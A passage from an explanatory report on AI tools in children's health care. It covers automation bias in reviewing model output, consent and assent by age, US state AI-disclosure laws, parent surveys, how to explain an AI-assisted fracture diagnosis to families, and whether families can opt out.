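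The nurse can't easily catch some of these errors because she wasn't in the operating theatre. The surgeon was there and could read the summary before the child leaves, although this would use up some of the time the tool saves.

### Whether more accurate models make errors harder to catch

Accuracy figures for language models go out of date quickly. Barile and colleagues' 2024 test of ChatGPT on paediatric cases is already dated, because OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. *Can AI think like a physician?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a more recent test of 21 models on general medical cases. The models were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the earlier, open-ended reasoning. If the same is true in paediatrics, the models would help least when a clinician knows little except that a baby has a fever, but the test did not focus on children and newer models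 may do better.

An accurate model doesn't necessarily make its user accurate. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently missed much of the benefit they could have gained from the model. Doctors who learn of this result may decide to trust models more, but they would then also accept more of the models' errors.

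Errors will probably become harder to notice as models improve. Doctors who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one, as seems to happen with other reliable systems. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be plausible, or to concern unusual patients whom few doctors know how to treat without help, such as a premature baby with a rare metabolic disease.

If doctors catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, patients may end up better or worse off, depending on how much it improves. Small improvements in accuracy are the most likely to lead to worse care. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its answers and doctors catch 60% of the errors, so that 4% of answers remain wrong. If a new version is wrong in 5%, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only 10% of the errors, 4.5% remain wrong. If the new version were wrong in only 2%, patients would be better off even if doctors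 caught none of the errors.

Sánchez calls it plausible that the fluent, confident text of language models makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The two trials with deliberate errors put them in half the cases, so neither shows what doctors do when errors are rare. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage whether doctors believed it came from a human expert or a machine, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to advice from machines.

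A children's hospital could test the idea with invented patients. It would randomly assign doctors to see the same five wrong answers among either 10 cases or 100, and compare how many each group caught. The longer set would take most doctors several days, which may be why researchers prefer short tests with a high proportion of wrong answers.

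## What children and parents are told and what they can refuse

Families usually can't tell whether anyone reviewed an AI tool's output. A parent who hears that an X-ray is normal doesn't know whether a doctor read it unaided or glanced at it after a program had classified it as normal. Some American states now require clinicians to tell patients when they use AI. In California, however, a clinician's review can remove that duty, so a parent may not be told about the AI and has no way to judge how careful the review was.

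### Who decides at each age

For a young child, a parent or guardian gives permission and the child gives assent. Chng, Tern and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in AI for child health*, would likewise have a parent consent to the use of an AI device and let a younger child agree or object after hearing an explanation in words the child can understand. They base this partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children's views more weight as they mature. A newborn can't express a view, so the parents decide alone.

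In the United States, parents generally make medical decisions for their children until age 18. Exceptions, such as those for contraception or mental health care, vary by state.

In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment alone if he or she is "Gillick competent", a term that comes from a 1985 court case. The child must have enough maturity and intelligence for the decision, and complicated decisions require more of both. A 13-year-old might be able to consent to a splint but not to heart surgery. Parents can't overrule a competent child's consent, but if the child refuses, the doctor can still get consent from a parent.

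Patients don't have to understand how an X-ray machine works before they agree to an X-ray, and a 15-year-old with a sore wrist doesn't have to understand the neural network that helps read the image. But patients need to know more when the software's output is the main reason for a serious treatment. If a doctor proposes hormone injections for a 14-year-old because a program puts his bone age two years behind his real age, the boy can't weigh the proposal properly unless he knows that the figure is a program's estimate and how far off such estimates tend to be.

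### What a family needs to know

A family could judge an AI tool's part in a decision if they knew that the clinician used it, how it affected the decision, whether anyone had tested it on children of the same age, and who checked its output. Parents who are told only that the clinician used AI have little to ask about, but if they also learn that the doctor disagreed with the software, they can ask why.

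Whether a tool has been tested in children matters most when its result is reassuring. Chng and colleagues cite software for detecting spinal fractures in adults that found only 36% of mild fractures in children. A parent who hears that "the computer found nothing" will probably be relieved. If the doctor also mentions the 36% detection rate, the parent has good reason to ask for another look.

How much to tell a child depends on the child's age. A seven-year-old can understand that a computer helped and that the doctor made the decision. Most 15-year-olds can understand all four facts and should hear them directly rather than through a parent.

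Parents of newborns need all four but may be in no state to ask, so staff can't wait for their questions. In the focus groups reported in *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, one parent said, "Little did we know about what to ask there." Parents sometimes found out about medical decisions days after staff had made them, and they wanted more information in general, including about AI.

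Chng and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to keep the log of a tool's inputs and outputs until the patient is 21. Someone treated as a baby could then find out as an adult what part the software played.

### State laws on telling patients

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so American notice rules come mainly from the states. These four are in force:

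| Law | In force since | What triggers the notice | Does a clinician's review remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Generative AI writes a message about a patient's health | Yes |
| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | No |
| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | A provider uses AI in relation to a health service or treatment | No |
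| Louisiana Act 649 | 1 August 2026 | A professional records a visit for AI to transcribe | No |

None of them requires the clinician to tell the family whether anyone tested the tool on children, or who checked its output.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to begin any AI-written letter or email about a patient's health with a notice that AI generated it, and to explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay on the screen throughout. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills, or any message that a licensed or certified clinician has "read and reviewed". Legislators added the exemption for reviewed messages by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill.

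Suppose a mother asks through a hospital's website how much ibuprofen to give her two-year-old. AI drafts a reply, and a nurse approves it after four seconds. The mother receives the reply without a notice that AI drafted it. If the nurse had never opened the draft, the reply would begin with that notice. The law doesn't define a review or set a minimum length for one, so four seconds may well be enough to make the notice unnecessary.

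If AI writes 1,000 such replies, 50 are wrong, and nurses correct 30 of those, the other 20 reach families with no notice that AI wrote them. Without review, all 50 would reach families, each with a notice. Families are better off with the review, provided the nurses don't introduce errors into many correct replies. But a parent who receives one of the 20 wrong replies has less reason to question it than if it had carried a notice.

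There is a case for the exemption, because a nurse who approves a message takes responsibility for it, as a doctor does for a letter a secretary typed. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to pay for the nurse's time. Requiring the message to name the reviewer and mention the AI draft would be better still, since it would add only one line and tell the parent whom to call. European data-protection law has a similar weakness, because families can lose their right to an explanation of an automated decision when a human is meaningfully involved.

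In Texas, SB 1188 requires practitioners who use diagnostic AI to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. HB 149, part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), allows the notice to go to a patient's "personal representative", who for a young child will normally be a parent. The provider must give the notice by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

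The HB 149 notice may not tell the parent much. It must be in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page and only has to disclose that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A sleeping baby whose scan is read by AI isn't interacting with the system. Reed Smith calls the wording clunky but expects the Texas authorities to apply it to AI in health care generally. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and only after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. A parent can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the law.

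SB 1188 also covers guardians' access to a minor's electronic health record (Pierce, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*). The record could show a parent more than the notice does. It could also reveal something a teenager told the doctor in confidence, if an AI-written summary includes it.

Louisiana's law covers AI scribes and requires the professional to tell the patient aloud before recording starts, according to Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026). Several states have gone further in mental health care. A brief from the AMA, the largest US doctors' association, lists laws on AI in mental health services in Illinois, Nevada and Utah. Bills modelled on the Illinois law would require therapists to get consent before using AI to prepare session notes, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

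Patients can also receive very little information. Manatt Health describes an early 2026 proposal from a Colorado working group that would mostly require hospitals and clinics to give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies. This notice could be part of another document. The federal government may also weaken state rules, since a presidential order in late 2025 set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws.

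### What child-rights and paediatric bodies recommend

Chng and colleagues recommend telling families more than these laws require. They say parents and children should know that a tool is in use, how it reaches its decisions and what its limits are. If nobody has evaluated it in children, the doctor should be cautious and tell the parents and any child competent to decide. In the United States, this would often be hard because most device labels don't mention age. The doctor might only be able to say that they can't find out whether anyone has tested the tool on children, but that would still be worth saying if the result mattered.

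Chng and colleagues base their recommendations on UNICEF's 2021 policy guidance on AI for children, which covers AI in general. UNICEF wants AI systems to respect children's rights to protection, services and a say in decisions, and wants families to receive explanations suited to the child's age. Chng and colleagues add clinical details, such as checking a device's indications for use before using it on a child. They rate the evidence for all their recommendations as expert opinion.

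As of early 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) had issued no recommendations on medical AI for children, and neither had its British counterpart. The AAP did have a policy on off-label use of medical devices, in which it calls the practice common and often appropriate, even for the highest-risk devices. AAP researchers have since surveyed paediatricians about their use of AI and their concerns. Gottschlich, Kist and colleagues (2026) presented this work at a conference, but a survey is not guidance on what doctors should disclose.

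The AAP's device policy is a poor guide for AI. A surgeon can see whether an adult screw fits a teenager's hip, but a doctor who runs an adult X-ray reader on a toddler may have no way to tell whether it works. Chng and colleagues argue that AI behaves unpredictably on patients unlike those in its training data. They want new standards of evidence for off-label AI, which seems right. Until those exist, doctors should at least tell parents when they use AI off-label.

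### What families want

Most parents in surveys accept AI in their child's care as long as a clinician stays in charge. A widely reported result, that more than 75% of parents are receptive, comes from *Most Parents Welcome Use of AI in Pediatric Emergency Department* (2022), a press release from Lurie Children's Hospital. It is based on *Parental Perceptions on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Acute Care* (2022), by Sriram Ramgopal and colleagues, who asked a panel of 1,620 Chicago parents to imagine a child with a respiratory illness in an emergency department. Despite the press release's headline, they didn't survey parents in an emergency department.

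About 77% of the parents were comfortable with a computer program deciding whether the child needed antibiotics or blood tests, or reading an X-ray. The most common hope (64%) was that a program would find something a human had missed, and the most common fear (63%) was a diagnostic error. Black parents had 1.67 times white parents' odds of being uncomfortable, although the confidence interval (1.03 to 2.70) only just excludes no difference.

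A second survey, *Perceptions of artificial intelligence assisted care for children with a respiratory complaint*, took place in a children's emergency department, where 254 of the 279 caregivers approached took part. Of these, 84.6% were comfortable with AI helping to read a chest X-ray, and 93.5% would want to know if AI was part of their child's care. Parents can evidently be comfortable with a tool and still want to be told about it, so a hospital can't treat their comfort as a reason not to tell them.

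Two British surveys asked parents and young people the same questions about AI and bone X-rays. *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* (Agarwal, Salami and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 146 parents and other carers. *How I would like AI used for my imaging* (Lee, Salami and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 171 people aged 6 to 23.

| Share who agreed | Parents and carers | Young people |
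|---|---|---|
| AI would be more accurate than doctors or nurses | 64% | 43% |
| I want to know how accurate the AI is | 72% | 71% |
| I would like to be asked for permission first | 71% | 64% |
| Even if AI is better, I prefer a doctor or nurse to check | 66% | 54% |
| AI should only check human judgement, not act by itself | 73% | 64% |

The young people had an average age of 19, so the survey shows little about what a seven-year-old would want. Both surveys recruited online, partly through a charity for people with brittle bones. Of the carers whose child had broken a bone, 79% said the first X-ray reading had missed the break. The usual rate is 5–19%, so these carers had more reason than most to want more accurate readings.

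Many carers expected the AI to be more accurate than a doctor and still wanted a doctor to check it. This makes sense if the doctor catches the AI's errors without adding many new ones. But the question didn't include how many errors a check would catch, and the bone-age experiment in Taiwan showed that reviewers can make an accurate tool's results worse. One carer suggested that doctors should reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result.

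Attitudes also vary with education. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Healthcare* (Berghea et al., 2024), a survey at specialist children's clinics, found that 54.5% of caregivers who had only finished high school were averse to AI involvement, compared with 22.2% of those with postgraduate degrees. Most caregivers accepted AI if a human supervised it and the doctor explained it in detail, so a link to a web page is unlikely to satisfy the parents who are most uneasy.

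### One fracture explained to three people

Suppose a child has fallen off a scooter and hurt a wrist. The emergency doctor examines the wrist and sees a slight buckle in the bone on the X-ray. The software has marked no fracture, but the doctor decides on a splint. The software performs about as well as the product tested in Leipzig, which missed a fracture in roughly 8% of the children's X-rays that showed one.

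The doctor might tell the parent: "There's a small break here, where it hurts when I press. We also use a computer program to look for breaks, and it didn't mark this one. When doctors tested it on children, it missed about 8 in every 100 breaks, and this is a kind it tends to miss. I examined the wrist before I saw its answer. A children's X-ray specialist will look tomorrow, and we'll call you if she disagrees."

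If the patient is seven, the doctor might tell him: "This is a picture of the bones in your arm. A computer checked it and so did I. The computer didn't find anything, but I think this bone has a little dent, and that's why it's sore. A splint will keep it still while it gets better. Can you point to the sorest place? Would you like a blue splint or a green one?"

The doctor shouldn't ask the child whether he wants a splint if he is going to get one anyway. The doctor can let him choose the colour and ask him where it hurts, because his answer could show that the doctor is looking at the wrong spot. The AI's error rate would mean nothing to him.

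A 15-year-old should hear what the parent heard, and see the X-ray if she wants to. The doctor might add, "The program and I disagree, so you can ask me why. You can also ask what happens to your X-ray afterwards." In England, she can probably consent to the splint herself. The doctor should also spend a few minutes alone with her, in case the injury didn't come from a scooter fall and she doesn't want to say so in front of her parents.

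### Whether a family can refuse

AB 3030 and the two Texas laws create duties to inform families about AI, but no right to refuse it or to be offered care without it. *A call for responsible innovation in pediatric health care* (Chamarthi, Kaur and Kashyap, 2026) argues that families should have precise ways to opt out, but doesn't explain how these would work for a tool that is already part of routine care.

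Some tools, such as AI scribes, are easy to refuse. The doctor can leave the recorder off and type the notes, and Phelps Dunbar advises hospitals to keep that option. An image reader is harder to refuse because it may process every X-ray before anyone has spoken to the parents. The radiologist can ignore the AI's result, which helps a parent who fears a wrong reading but not one who worries about the child's data, as 55% of the British carers did.

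A sepsis alert is the hardest tool to refuse, since it runs in the background on every child's record. If the hospital switched it off for one child, a nurse who usually relies on it might take the lack of an alert as reassuring. The hospital could reasonably keep the alert on and promise that nobody will treat the child because of the alert alone.

Probably only a minority would refuse. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey at a fracture clinic in which 16 of 163 caregivers (10%) were uncomfortable with any use of AI. They may have good reasons. Black parents in Chicago were more uneasy than white parents, and the sepsis model tested in New York later missed most of the Black children who had sepsis.

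Courts can overrule parents who refuse treatment that a child urgently needs. But a hospital would have little reason to go to court over an AI image reader if a radiologist could read the X-ray without it. If a clinician can do the same work without the AI and without much delay, the hospital should let the family opt out. If not, staff should tell the parents why they can't opt out, rather than leave them to find out for themselves.

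A teenager and a parent may also disagree. If a competent 15-year-old in England objects to an app that would analyse videos of her, her parent's consent might be legally enough. The doctor would still need her to make the videos, so it would be sensible to look for another way to assess her.

### Whether parents catch errors

Parents know things about a child that aren't in the record. A parent may know that the child had paracetamol an hour ago, or notice that the weight on the screen is last year's. Parents can also tell when a child with developmental delays isn't behaving as usual, which might have helped with the sepsis cases missed in Philadelphia.

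Parents are much less likely to notice other kinds of error. Few could tell a growth plate from a fracture, or know that a model trained on adults may misclassify a toddler's heart rate. Nobody seems to have measured how many of an AI tool's errors parents catch, or how often a parent persuades a doctor to reject a correct result.

Parents might even make some AI errors harder to correct. Of the British carers who reported a missed fracture, 86% thought AI would be more accurate than doctors or nurses, compared with 64% of all carers. If the software wrongly marks a fracture and the doctor rejects the finding, a parent with that history may insist on a cast.

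Parents also need someone to listen to them. In the newborn focus groups, parents with little medical knowledge often felt that staff could overlook what they had to say. A nurse can ask parents whether the child's weight, medicines and allergies are recorded correctly and whether the child usually behaves this way, ideally before looking at the score.
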